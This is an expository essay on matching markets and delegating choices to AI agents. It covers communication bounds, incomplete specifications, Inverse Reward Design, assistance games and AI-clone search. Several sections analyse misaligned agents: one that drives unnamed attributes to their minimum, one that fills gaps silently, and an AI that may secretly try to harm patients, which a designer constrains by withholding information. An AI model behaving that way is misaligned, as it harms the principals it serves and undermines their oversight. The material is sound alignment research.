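Shi uses this model to compare four platform strategies. "Near-optimal" in the table means that no other protocol could guarantee much less communication for markets of that type, ignoring constants and a factor of log n. For central matching, the comparison covers only protocols in which everyone sends a single message without seeing anyone else's.

| Strategy | Near-optimal when | Bits per person | Examples |
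|---|---|---|---|
| Customers search | Providers' preferences are easy to describe | log n | Airbnb |
| Providers search | Customers' preferences are easy to describe | log n | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Both sides search | Neither side's are | √n to √n log n | Care.com |
| Central matching | Both sides' are | log n | TaskRabbit since 2014, Thumbtack since 2018 |

Airbnb hosts can enter their free dates in a calendar and will generally accept any guest who is clean, respectful and pays on time. Guests are pickier about location and amenities, so it makes sense to let them browse. On Care.com, where families look for nannies, both sides have preferences that are hard to specify in advance, and both can search and contact each other.

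Letting both sides search can greatly reduce the number of contacts. In one of Shi's examples, a provider's cost of serving a given customer is zero with probability 1/(2n) and 0.4 otherwise. Customers' values are similarly high only in rare cases. If only customers search, most of them keep contacting providers in the hope of finding one with zero cost, and the average customer makes at least 0.47n contacts, or 4,700 when n is 10,000. If providers first contact the few customers they could serve at no cost, everyone else can assume a cost of 0.4, and the average falls to 1.5 contacts per customer.

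Central matching suits standard jobs such as carpet cleaning, furniture assembly and mounting televisions. The platform sets prices and recommends several similar providers to each customer. Both sides say whether the match is about as good as the questionnaires allow, and the platform then makes as many of the mutually agreed matches as it can. The average number of recommendations per customer that Shi's guarantee requires is at most 3 ln n divided by the product of the two densities. With n = 10,000, that limit is about 34 if both densities are 0.9 and 110 if both are 0.5. Each group must also contain at least that many similar providers.

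TaskRabbit and Thumbtack both had providers bid for jobs before switching to central matching. Yelp instead began letting providers contact customers in 2020, as well as the reverse. These choices are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it, because the classification rests on plausible judgements about whose preferences are easy to describe, without measured densities, and a platform may change its design for many other reasons. Shi suggests that a platform could estimate describability by recording how many options people compare before they choose and how often they return interest when contacted.

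The theory implies that a central matchmaker should make the match only if both sides can describe what they want, and that anyone who can't should search for themselves. This is close to Shahidi and colleagues' conjecture, but the theory takes the questionnaire as given. An AI agent that learned more from a conversation than a form can record would raise the density and make central matching suitable for more markets. Researchers have since tested this possibility in a simulation with language models.

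### Where the number of attributes comes in

In these formulas, n is the number of people on each side (or, for Ashlagi and colleagues, on both sides together). None of the formulas contains the number of attributes, but the worst case requires preferences of very high dimension. *Subquadratic Algorithms for Succinct Stable Matching* (Künnemann, Moeller and colleagues, 2015) studies markets in which people rank each other by a weighted sum of d attributes, such as income, height and sense of humour. Each person can then be described by d attributes and d weights instead of a ranking of n names.

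The difference is large when d is small. By Jamieson and Nowak's count of possible rankings, a person who cares about ten attributes could identify their ranking of 10,000 people in at most about 270 bits, provided that everyone's attributes are public. An arbitrary ranking takes about 118,000 bits. So if attributes are public and their contributions add up, the number of bits each person must communicate can grow in proportion to n only if the number of attributes grows almost as fast as the number of people. Künnemann and colleagues note that representing every possible set of rankings takes n − 1 attributes.

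They also show that computing the matching may remain slow with far fewer attributes. If d grows faster than log n, the computing time grows roughly as n², assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain logic problems. This slows the computation but doesn't make it harder for people to describe their preferences.

In Shi's model, dimension matters through the features the questionnaire omits. Suppose it omits m features of a provider, each of which independently has a one in two chance of suiting the customer and changes the customer's value by more than ε. That value is then within ε of its maximum only if all m features suit, so the density is 1/2^m, which is 1/8 for three features and 1/128 for seven. When n is 10,000, seven omitted features are enough to push the density below 1/√n, or 1/100, the lowest level at which Shi proves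 that having the other side search is near-optimal.

A single attribute missing from the questionnaire can make a preference hard to describe if few people have that attribute, but a long list of attributes does no harm if the questionnaire covers them all. Suppose someone wants a partner who makes them laugh, and only one person in a thousand does. The density is then at most 1/1,000, however simple the rest of the preference is. The undescribed part of a preference increases the communication needed to find a match, and this part is more likely to be large when the preference involves more attributes.

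### Correlated tastes and the effort of forming a preference

The lower communication requirements depend on idiosyncratic tastes being independent. In practice, customers who like the same chatty plumber probably have something in common. Shi's search protocols still reach a good outcome when tastes are correlated, but the limits on the number of contacts may not hold. When customers search, those limits require only the providers' costs to be independent, and customers' tastes can be correlated in any way. A platform may also be able to estimate a common pattern, such as some customers being more expensive for everybody to serve, and remove it, in which case correlation can help. But the preferences behind the bound of n bits per person are also correlated, in a contrived way, as Ashlagi and colleagues point out.

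A more important omission for delegation is the effort of finding out what one wants. In most of these models, people already know their preferences. When customers search in Shi's model, each contacts the most promising of perhaps 10,000 providers, but Shi counts only the message, not the effort of comparing providers. Ashlagi and colleagues do count this effort. People in their model learn their preferences by asking themselves which option in a set they like best, and they need about √n such questions, again ignoring powers of log n. But picking a favourite from 10,000 firms counts as one question, the same as choosing between two.

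Durvasula (2022), in *Utility-Based Communication Requirements for Stable Matching in Large Markets*, instead assumes that people begin with rough estimates of their utilities and refine them as they communicate. The errors in these estimates shrink over time but may be larger in bigger markets. If people prefer partners who are close to them in a space of attributes, measured by straight-line distance, the right stable matching can be guaranteed in arbitrarily large markets only if learning one's preferences gets no harder as the market grows. This condition seems unlikely to hold when people have to meet the candidates.

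With AI agents, the effort of forming preferences matters more than the number of bits. A complete ranking of 10,000 people fits into about 15 kilobytes, which two computers can exchange almost instantly. Forming the ranking takes much longer, since it may require interviews or first dates. An agent with an accurate model of its principal could answer every question in a protocol without consulting the principal. The bounds therefore limit AI agents mainly to the extent that the agents have to ask people for the answers.

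## The theory of what an agent does with an incomplete description

Asking questions takes time, so an agent usually acts on a description that leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed an agent that gives no weight to the missing part. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes, and more of each is always better, but the specification covers only J of them. Resources are limited, so eventually the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent keeps raising its score on the specified attributes until it can go no further.

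Suppose a tenant can pay £1,200 a month, and the market offers flats with every split of that money between size, location, quiet and light. The tenant's utility is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, in hundreds of pounds, so each extra pound spent on an attribute adds less than the one before. The best flat has £300 on each attribute, which gives a utility of 4 × √3 = 6.93. If the tenant mentions only size and location, the agent picks a flat with £600 on each and nothing on the other two, and utility falls to 2 × √6 = 4.90. If the tenant mentions only size, the agent spends everything on it, and utility is √12 = 3.46.

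### Why the unnamed attributes lose

Suppose the agent has settled on a flat where part of the rent still pays for quiet, an attribute the principal didn't name. Moving a pound from quiet to size, a named attribute, would raise the agent's score without changing the rent, so the agent can't have finished. If it settles anywhere, every unnamed attribute must therefore be at its minimum, however carefully the principal weighted the named ones.

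An unnamed attribute at its minimum may do little harm, as in a dim flat, or be dangerous, as in a flat with a gas leak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the principal, which is typically true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that an unnamed attribute can fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, however low, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that the agent eventually reduces the principal's utility to that level. In the example the harm is limited, because spending on quiet can't fall below zero. If utility were the sum of the logarithms instead, a flat with nothing spent on quiet would be infinitely bad.

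The agent may also raise the tenant's utility before lowering it. Suppose the tenant's current flat has £100 each spent on size and location and £500 each on quiet and light, for a utility of 6.47. An agent that gradually shifts money to size and location first raises utility to 6.93, when the split is even. If it continues, utility drops below its starting level once quiet and light have less than £100 each, and ends at 4.90. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a recommender system that pursues advertising revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also care about content diversity and community well-being.

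When all attributes count equally, a tenant who names J of L attributes gets √(J/L) of the best possible utility, so only the share named matters. Naming half of them gives 71 per cent whether there are four attributes or forty. But people can probably name only a handful, and naming three gives 87 per cent if there are four attributes and 32 per cent if there are thirty. The argument also depends on trade-offs between attributes. If newer buildings are both quieter and brighter, a tenant who asks for quiet gets light as well.

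### Teachers, builders and vases

Economists had already made a similar argument about human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal example is a contractor renovating a house. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and courtesy and care, which the owner can't. The job is worth nothing to the owner without some courtesy and care. The contractor cares only about the total amount of attention the job takes, enjoys working up to a point, and until then will divide that attention however the owner asks. But if the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, however small,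 the contractor will attend only to punctuality. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward punctuality, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do reward it.

There is an exception when one task makes the other easier. Rewarding test scores is more attractive if teaching basic skills also makes creative thinking easier to teach. This corresponds to the case where attributes move together.

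The fixed wage works because a contractor without a bonus still does decent work. An agent that only maximises a stated score has no such habit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield nevertheless conclude that AI designers may do better to reward an easily measured goal weakly, or not at all, when other goals are hard to reward. A self-driving car that is rewarded too strongly for speed may stop making room for other drivers.

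A more important lesson from contract law is that people can hire each other on incomplete contracts because both sides expect the same terms to fill the gaps. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. Nobody mentioned vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract walks around it, knowing that courts and customs supply implied terms and that breaking the vase could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience.

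Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to consult such outside norms. They think building a community's norms directly into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer depends so much on the situation. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients.

### When the agent fills the gaps

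Language models now supply many of the implied terms in a request. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them on people's ratings of their answers. A chatbot asked for a cheap flat near the office will not recommend one without a roof. For present systems, it is therefore more accurate to assume that the model gives unnamed attributes roughly the weight that people usually do, rather than zero weight.

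In the example, let each square root have its own weight. The tenant gives size and location a weight of 1 each and says so. A typical tenant also gives quiet and light a weight of 1 each, but this tenant says nothing about them.

| Tenant's weights on quiet and light | Best possible utility | Agent ignores both | Agent assumes typical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6.93 | 4.90 | 6.93 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 7.35 | 4.90 | 6.93 |
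| 2 and 0 | 8.49 | 4.90 | 6.93 |
| 0 and 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.46 |

A typical tenant loses nothing, the tenant in the second row loses 6 per cent, and the one in the third row loses 18 per cent. The tenant in the last row mentioned only size and location because nothing else mattered to them, so the literal agent chooses perfectly for them, while the agent with common sense wastes half the rent.

If the tenant's weights and the agent's assumed weights are drawn as two arrows from the same point, the share of the best possible utility that the tenant gets is the cosine of the angle between them. A tenant whose weights differ slightly from the typical ones therefore loses very little utility, but larger differences cause disproportionately larger losses.

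Assuming typical weights for the attributes a person leaves out greatly weakens the link between dimension and loss. Suppose there are thirty attributes, and tenants' weights vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and are never negative. The tenant states three weights correctly. An agent that ignores the other 27 attributes achieves roughly a third of the best possible utility, while one that assumes typical weights for them achieves about 91 per cent. With 300 attributes and three stated weights, the agent that ignores the rest falls to about a tenth, and the one that assumes typical weights stays at about 90 per cent. If tastes vary twice as much, however, the agent that assumes typical weights achieves only about 74 per cent with thirty attributes. The loss for an agent with good defaults therefore depends mainly on how much the tenant differs from other people.

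For matching problems, this suggests that good defaults help most with services such as carpet cleaning, where customers want much the same thing, and least with choosing a partner, where tastes are more personal. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows what is typical. If its training data mostly reflect one group, people outside that group bear more of the loss.

A principal can reduce the loss by describing only what is unusual about them. A wheelchair user will probably mention step-free access without being asked. But the principal has to know what the agent assumes, and people don't always know which of their tastes are unusual.

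### Reading the request as evidence

An agent can also learn from what a request leaves out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat its stated goal as evidence about the true goal. They compare this to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to imply that some are not, since a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

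The method assumes that the designer wrote the specification with a particular environment in mind, and that it works fairly well there. In the model, the probability that a designer with true weights w writes a given specification is proportional to exp(βV). Here V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour the specification produces in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing specifications. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights, given the specification.

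Suppose the tenant wrote the request while looking at listings in a quiet suburb. They would have chosen the same flat there however much they valued quiet, so the agent can't infer that weight from the request. If the search moves to the city centre, the agent should treat the weight on quiet as unknown. If the tenant had been comparing quiet flats with noisy ones and still didn't mention noise, the agent could reasonably conclude that noise matters little to them.

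Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The designer specified rewards for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but forgot that lava might exist. The training maps had no lava, but lava made up 5 per cent of the terrain in the test maps. An agent that took the specification literally often walked into the lava. The new agent treated the specification as uninformative about lava and chose the route with the best outcome under the least favourable reward weights. In the simpler versions of the test, it reliably avoided lava. Both agents did worse when a classifier that had not been trained on lava first sorted the terrain into known types.

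This caution also makes the agent avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The true goal must be among the possibilities the agent considers, and the simple model of the designer's errors leaves out systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the agent must know in advance: the specification, the alternatives the designer could have written, and the behaviour each would produce in the original environment. A chatbot asked to find a flat seldom knows which flats its user had in mind when making the request.

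### Learning while helping

Assistance games extend the idea from one specification to everything the principal does. A person and an AI agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent's reward depends on the true goal, so the agent gains by watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual training on human ratings. Because raters judge single answers, that training discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging, so the model may fill a gap in the user's instructions without telling them.

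Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier assistance games. The assistant predicts what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

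In simulations, a model of a human player working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71 per cent of the house. With the assistant, it placed or broke 158 and completed 80 per cent. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

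The number of possible goals was therefore not an obstacle in itself, because real houses have a lot of structure. But the players knew exactly what they wanted and could show it one block at a time, and each block was easy to place and remove. Someone choosing a job can't know exactly what they want or show it in such small, reversible steps.

An assistance game also depends on a good model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the agent learns from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting, which determines how likely the action was under each goal. Suppose a person can place a block either on top or to the side, and either would lead to the shape they want. The person may deliberately choose the placement that rules out other shapes, but an agent that thinks the choice was random will learn nothing from it.

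### Correcting the agent, or choosing from a list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to protect the unnamed attributes. One is to forbid the agent to change them. Any gain on the named attributes is then a real gain, but the agent may be unable to make one. In the example of the flat, where £100 each is spent on size and location and £500 each on quiet and light, an agent that may not change quiet or light has no money to add to size or location.

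The other is for the principal to check in regularly and change the specification. This works if the principal always names the attributes where an extra pound would help most, and if the agent takes only small steps between checks and lowers unnamed attributes no more than it must. Without the last condition, the agent might ruin an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, and the only safe instruction would be to switch the agent off immediately.

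Combining the two methods works better than using either alone. At each step, the principal names the attribute where an extra pound helps most and the one where it helps least, and the agent adjusts those two and leaves the rest unchanged. Starting from the same flat, the tenant first names size and quiet. The agent sets both to £300, and utility rises from 6.47 to 6.70. The tenant then names location and light, and utility reaches its maximum of 6.93. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always approaches the best outcome, even though the principal describes only two attributes at a time, provided that each attribute has diminishing returns and each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others.

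The principal must see each result and judge which attributes now matter most, and the agent must be able to hold the others constant. People looking for flats do something similar when they ask for a place like their present one but closer to work. That request covers dozens of attributes, as long as the agent can find out what the present flat is like.

A shortlist needs only one round. Suppose the agent knows that size and location matter equally, but not whether quiet or light matters. It could offer four flats: one with £600 each on size and location, one with £300 on each of the four attributes, one with £400 each on size, location and quiet, and one with £400 each on size, location and light. Every tenant in the table would find a flat with at least 94 per cent of their best possible utility. But if the agent chose the four flats with the highest scores on size and location alone,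 all of them would have almost nothing spent on quiet and light.

A good shortlist therefore varies the attributes the principal didn't mention. Each attribute that might matter doubles the number of flats needed to cover every combination, so ten attributes would take 1,024 flats. The tenant must also be able to judge the missing attributes from what the agent shows them, and photographs show light better than noise.

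### When delegation still pays

Perfect agreement is too strict a test for delegation, because people hire doctors and financial advisers whose priorities differ from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) weighs how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the choices it has access to.

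To delegate every possible decision, a principal must agree with the agent almost completely. If they have the same values, the principal must totally trust the agent's estimates. This means that if the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the principal must expect that too. If their values may differ, the principal must be willing to adopt the agent's ranking of any two actions after learning what the agent believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues prove this assuming that both maximise expected utility and that the agent knows its own beliefs and values.

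Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less agreement between the person and the agent. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of rain and will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at an unknown price. The person believes the agent is so timid that it will forecast a 60 per cent chance when rain is certain and 40 per cent when there will be none. At a price of 90 cents, the agent always declines, although the person would accept after hearing a forecast of 60 per cent. Even so, the person expects delegating to be no worse than betting without the forecast, whatever the price.

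Better information doesn't always outweigh different values. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average. Before Bob decides, he can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box. If he shared her values, delegating to him would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which reduces her average to 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding for herself.

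Delegating can be worthwhile when the agent has access to more options. Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two better ones. The average payoff per box rises from 0.67 to 1.90 if Bob chooses, so Alice would gain even if he charged her 1 per box. An agent that can search more flats or job openings than a person could ever look at has the same kind of advantage.

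A larger market, though, helps only if the description is good enough for the agent to find the better options in it, and with an incomplete description it can do harm. Suppose the market has only two flats. The first has £300 on each of size, location, quiet and light, and the second has £400 each on size and location and £200 each on quiet and light. An agent that considers only size and location picks the second, and a typical tenant gets 6.83. If a flat with £600 each on size and location and nothing on quiet or light comes on the market, the agent switches to it and the tenant gets 4.90.

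People can learn by trial and error which decisions to delegate. In the extended version, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) model this as a repeated choice between acting and delegating. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better option. They consider this approach suitable for frequent, low-stakes decisions, which would include weekly groceries but not marriage.

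The best agent also depends on which decisions people keep for themselves. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study users who can't articulate every preference and who delegate whole categories of decisions, based on how well the agent does in each. Suppose a booking agent has to set the highest price to pay for a ticket. For business trips the right limit is always £1,000. For personal trips it is £100 or £300, depending on market conditions that only the agent can see. The agent can't tell the two kinds of trip apart. If both are equally common and accuracy is measured by squared error, the most accurate agent sets limits of £550 and £650, and a traveller would do better on personal trips by guessing £200. An agent built only for personal trips gets every one of them right, and the traveller can handle business trips alone.

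Defaults should therefore reflect the people and cases the agent will serve, not an average over everyone. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. It becomes manageable in some cases, such as when the user and the agent observe independent features whose effects on the right action add up.

All the remedies so far involve telling the agent more, but that is risky if the agent may be working against its principal. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a treatment that is worth +1 to patients it helps and −1 to those it harms. In one group, 4/9 of patients would benefit. A designer lets an AI choose whom to treat, without knowing whether it will try to help or to harm. The designer can fix the share of patients treated and limit what the AI learns about them. The designer weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best by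 3/8.

If the AI has unlimited information and treats 4/9 of patients, it could choose exactly those who benefit or only those who don't. The payoff is 4/9 at best and −4/9 at worst, for a weighted average of −1/9, which is worse than treating nobody. Now suppose the designer withholds information so that every patient the AI could pick has at least a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and lets it treat only 1/6 of the group. The payoff is then 1/6 at best and −1/18 at worst, for a weighted average of 1/36, so delegating is better than treating nobody.

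The restriction lets the AI learn who is certain to benefit, but not who is certain to be harmed. For groups in which most patients benefit, the reverse restriction is best. Limiting the number of treatments without limiting information doesn't improve the trade-off, because each unit of gain in the best case still comes with a unit of loss in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang also show that a cautious designer should delegate first in the groups where the chance of benefit is closest to even. In their example, as the designer becomes more worried, delegation ends first for patients over 75 (10 per cent of whom benefit), then for those aged 40 to 75 (70 per cent), and last for those under 40 (44 per cent).

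The model covers only an AI that is entirely loyal or entirely hostile and that knows exactly how a patient's chance of benefiting depends on the information the AI receives. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. An agent that means well but hasn't heard about the noise falls between these extremes, and withholding information about the tenant would only make its choice worse.

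## The theory of searching through imperfect AI representations

An agent that can look through more options than its principal is useful only if it can tell which ones are good. Suppose an AI agent scores 10,000 possible partners, employees or plumbers, but the scores are only loosely related to how well each person would suit the principal. The principal could instead meet a few people at random and choose the best of them. A convenient measure of how useful the agent is would be the number of people the principal would have to meet to choose as well as the agent does.

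### How many meetings a score is worth

Let r be the correlation between the agent's scores and true compatibility, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Someone who scores z then has an expected compatibility of only r × z, because part of any high score is error. So if the agent picks the highest of n scores, its pick has an expected compatibility of r times the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. David and Galambos proved this rule, as Pham recounts in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020).

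According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three draws, 1.03 for four and 3.85 for 10,000. An agent with r = 0.25 and 10,000 candidates therefore picks someone 0.25 × 3.85 = 0.96 standard deviations above average, which is about as good as the best of three or four people met at random. With r = 0.5, the agent's pick is 1.93 standard deviations above average, and the principal would have to meet 22 or 23 people to match it.

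| Correlation r | Average compatibility of the pick from 10,000 | Equivalent meetings, pool of 10,000 | Equivalent meetings, pool of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | 22 to 23 | about 81 |
| 0.75 | 2.89 | about 310 | about 4,400 |

The last column uses a large-sample formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). A weak agent gains little from a larger pool because the expected maximum grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of candidates. At r = 0.25, having a hundred times as many candidates is worth about two extra meetings, while doubling the correlation is worth about nineteen.

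The agent's pick is usually not the best person in the pool. With r = 0.25 and 20 candidates, the person with the highest score is the most compatible one only 11 per cent of the time. A principal can be happy with a very good match, so missing the best one matters less than the risk of a bad match. With r = 0.25 and 10,000 candidates, the pick has a 16 per cent chance of being less compatible than the average person, while the best of four people met at random has a 6 per cent chance.

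These figures assume that a meeting reveals compatibility perfectly, but first dates and job interviews don't. If the principal's impressions have a correlation of 0.5 with true compatibility, the principal learns less from each meeting, and the agent with r = 0.25 does as well as 22 or 23 meetings instead of three or four.

The number of attributes doesn't appear in this calculation. If compatibility is a weighted sum of independent attributes, like the tenant's utility, and the agent measures each attribute with correlation r, then its total score also has correlation r, whether there are three attributes or 300. Adding attributes makes the agent worse only if it reduces r.

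### People as points in a ball

Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025, revised January 2026) presents a model in which higher dimension makes the agent worse. An AI representation, or clone, is a model of a particular person that stands in for them in a search. Liang asks whether searching through any number of clones can make up for their errors.

Each person in the model is a point in a k-dimensional ball of radius 1, with one coordinate for each attribute. The person who is searching, called Subject, is at the centre. Everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, and Subject wants a match who is as close as possible. Closeness doesn't have to mean similarity. If Subject prefers opposites on some attribute, one can relabel that axis so the preferred values are near the centre.

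An AI representation is the person's true position plus a random error. The errors are independent across coordinates and normally distributed, each with variance σ². The platform compares Subject's representation with everyone else's and picks the closest match. Both representations in each comparison contain errors, so their difference has an error variance of 2σ² in each coordinate.

The alternative is for Subject to meet m random people, see exactly how close each one is and pick the closest. Liang defines the AI-equivalent sample size as the smallest m for which this method beats the platform, however many representations the platform holds.

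With one attribute, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, so the distance from Subject to a random person is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that all m people are further away than t is (1 − t)^m. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected distance to the closest person, 1/(m + 1).

A platform with an unlimited pool can find someone whose representation coincides with Subject's. The true distance between the two people is then the difference between their errors, which has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. If σ is 0.05, the average distance is about 0.0564, and adding more people to the pool can't reduce it. Meeting 16 people does slightly worse, with an expected distance of 1/17, or 0.0588, and meeting 17 does slightly better, with 1/18, or 0.0556, so the AI-equivalent sample size is 17.

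The same reasoning works with more attributes. A ball of radius t takes up a share t^k of the whole ball, so the chance that all m people are further away than t is (1 − t^k)^m. As m grows, the expected distance to the closest person falls towards zero, while the platform's errors keep its expected distance above a fixed minimum. The AI-equivalent sample size is therefore finite for every number of attributes, which is Liang's Proposition 1.

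A finite number can still be enormous. Liang's formulas imply the following AI-equivalent sample sizes for a small and a larger error:

| Attributes (k) | σ = 0.05 (variance 0.0025) | σ = 0.22 (variance 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | about 8,500 | 6 |
| 10 | about 2.5 million | 4 |
| 24 | about 84 billion | 2 |
| 600 | 2 | 2 |

With the small error and ten attributes, an unlimited platform is worth 2.5 million meetings, and even a platform with 10,000 people is worth roughly 2,500. It's very rare to meet someone who is close in ten respects, but a platform that represents people accurately can find one. So over a wide range, Liang's model gives a strong reason to use AI search when preferences have more dimensions. But with enough attributes, the number of meetings falls to two in both columns.

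### Why two meetings eventually win

Liang proves (Theorem 1) that the AI-equivalent sample size is exactly 2 whenever the number of personality dimensions, k, is sufficiently large, meaning that a subject does better on average by meeting two random people than by searching any number of AI representations.

The proof compares both methods with meeting a single random person. The average distance to that person is k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. With 150 attributes, half of all people are more than 0.995 away from the centre. Meeting a second person and choosing the closer one reduces the average distance by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), or about 1/(2k).

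For the platform, Liang shows that people whose representations are closer are also closer in reality, on average. The proof takes some work because increasing one coordinate doesn't always increase the distance. This result implies that a larger pool always helps and that no pool can do better than a perfect match between representations.

When two people's representations match perfectly, the probability that their true distance is t is proportional to t^(k−1) × exp(−t²/4σ²). The first factor reflects how much of the ball lies at that distance, and it is the same for a person chosen at random. The second factor contains all the information from the representations. When k is large, almost everyone is at a distance close to 1, where the second factor hardly varies, so the platform's pick is almost the same as a random one.

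Both advantages over a random person shrink as the number of attributes, k, grows, so the theorem depends on which shrinks faster. Liang states that the platform's advantage shrinks faster than 1/k. The estimates in the published proof are slightly too loose to establish this, but integrating by parts proves it and shows that the platform's advantage is about 1/(2σ²k²), where σ² is the error variance. With 100 attributes and an error variance of 0.05, the platform reduces the expected distance by 0.001, and a second meeting by 0.005.

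In the same example, an unlimited platform picks someone who is, on average, closer to Subject than about 53 per cent of people are. The closer of two people chosen at random is, on average, closer than 67 per cent.

The theorem also holds when Subject decides after each candidate whether to continue. If joining the platform costs more than meeting two people, Subject should not join when k is large enough.

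### How many attributes it takes

Liang doesn't derive how large k must be, but reports a simulation with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05, averaged over 1,000 runs. With ten attributes, the platform's pick was 0.37 away on average, compared with 0.87 for the closer of two people met in person. With 100 attributes, the distances were 0.982 and 0.985. From about 150 attributes, the closer of the two people met in person was a better match than the platform's pick.

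The reported settings don't quite fit these results. With one attribute, the simulated distance is 0.055, but if the error variance were 0.05, Liang's formula would give at least 0.25 even for an unlimited pool. A standard deviation of 0.05 (a variance of 0.0025) would explain the result. The pool may also have been larger than stated, since with ten attributes the simulation gives an average distance of 0.366, while even perfect representations of 10,000 people would give 0.379.

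The formulas imply that two meetings beat an unlimited pool from 24 attributes upward if the error variance σ² is 0.05, but only from 594 if it is 0.0025. This threshold is roughly 3/(2σ²), so halving the standard deviation of the error quadruples it. Liang also notes that the benefit of a larger pool is limited, but that for any fixed number of attributes, the expected distance falls to zero as the representations become perfect.

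Near the threshold, neither method helps much. With 150 attributes, a random person is at an average distance of 0.993, the closer of two is at 0.990, and even the closest of 10,000 people met in person would be at 0.937. Two random people differ in distance by only 0.007 on average, and Subject has to notice which one is closer. Liang justifies the assumption that Subject can do this by arguing that nobody knows better than we do whose company we enjoy. That may be true after a long acquaintance, but if Subject misjudges the distances even slightly after a first meeting, the advantage of meeting two people largely disappears when k is large.

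### People with less data

Some people leave much more data about themselves than others do, for example because they use social media more or care less about privacy. Liang extends the model to a data-rich group with a small error variance and a data-poor group with a larger one. The groups are the same size and their true attributes follow the same distribution, so each should supply half of the best matches.

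The platform still picks data-rich people more often. If somebody is very similar to Subject, an accurate representation of them will probably be close to Subject's, while an inaccurate one may be far from it. In a very large pool, the odds that the match is data-rich equal the probability that the combined error of the two representations has length less than 1 when the other person is data-rich, divided by the same probability when they are data-poor.

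Suppose Subject and the data-rich group have an error variance of 0.05 and the data-poor group has 0.1. The match then comes from the data-rich group about 50 per cent of the time with one attribute, 70 per cent with ten and 93 per cent with twenty. Liang proves that this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of attributes grows, or as the data-poor group's errors become much larger than the data-rich group's.

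This benefits Subject, because a data-rich person whose representation matches is more likely to be a good match in reality. It harms data-poor people, because everyone else's searches will also tend to miss them. An automated recruiter that interviews AI clones of job candidates, the example in Liang's 2026 talk *AI Clones and Creations*, could pass over suitable applicants just because it had less data about them. Someone who protects their privacy might then receive fewer job offers.

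### Do the errors grow with the number of attributes?

Adding attributes also makes the AI representation of each attribute worse. The ball always has a radius of 1, so people have less room to differ on each attribute as the number of attributes grows. With k attributes, the variance of each coordinate across the population is 1/(k + 2), while the error variance stays at σ². If σ² is 0.05, the correlation between a person's true value on an attribute and the value in their AI representation is 0.93 with one attribute, 0.79 with ten and 0.34 with 150.

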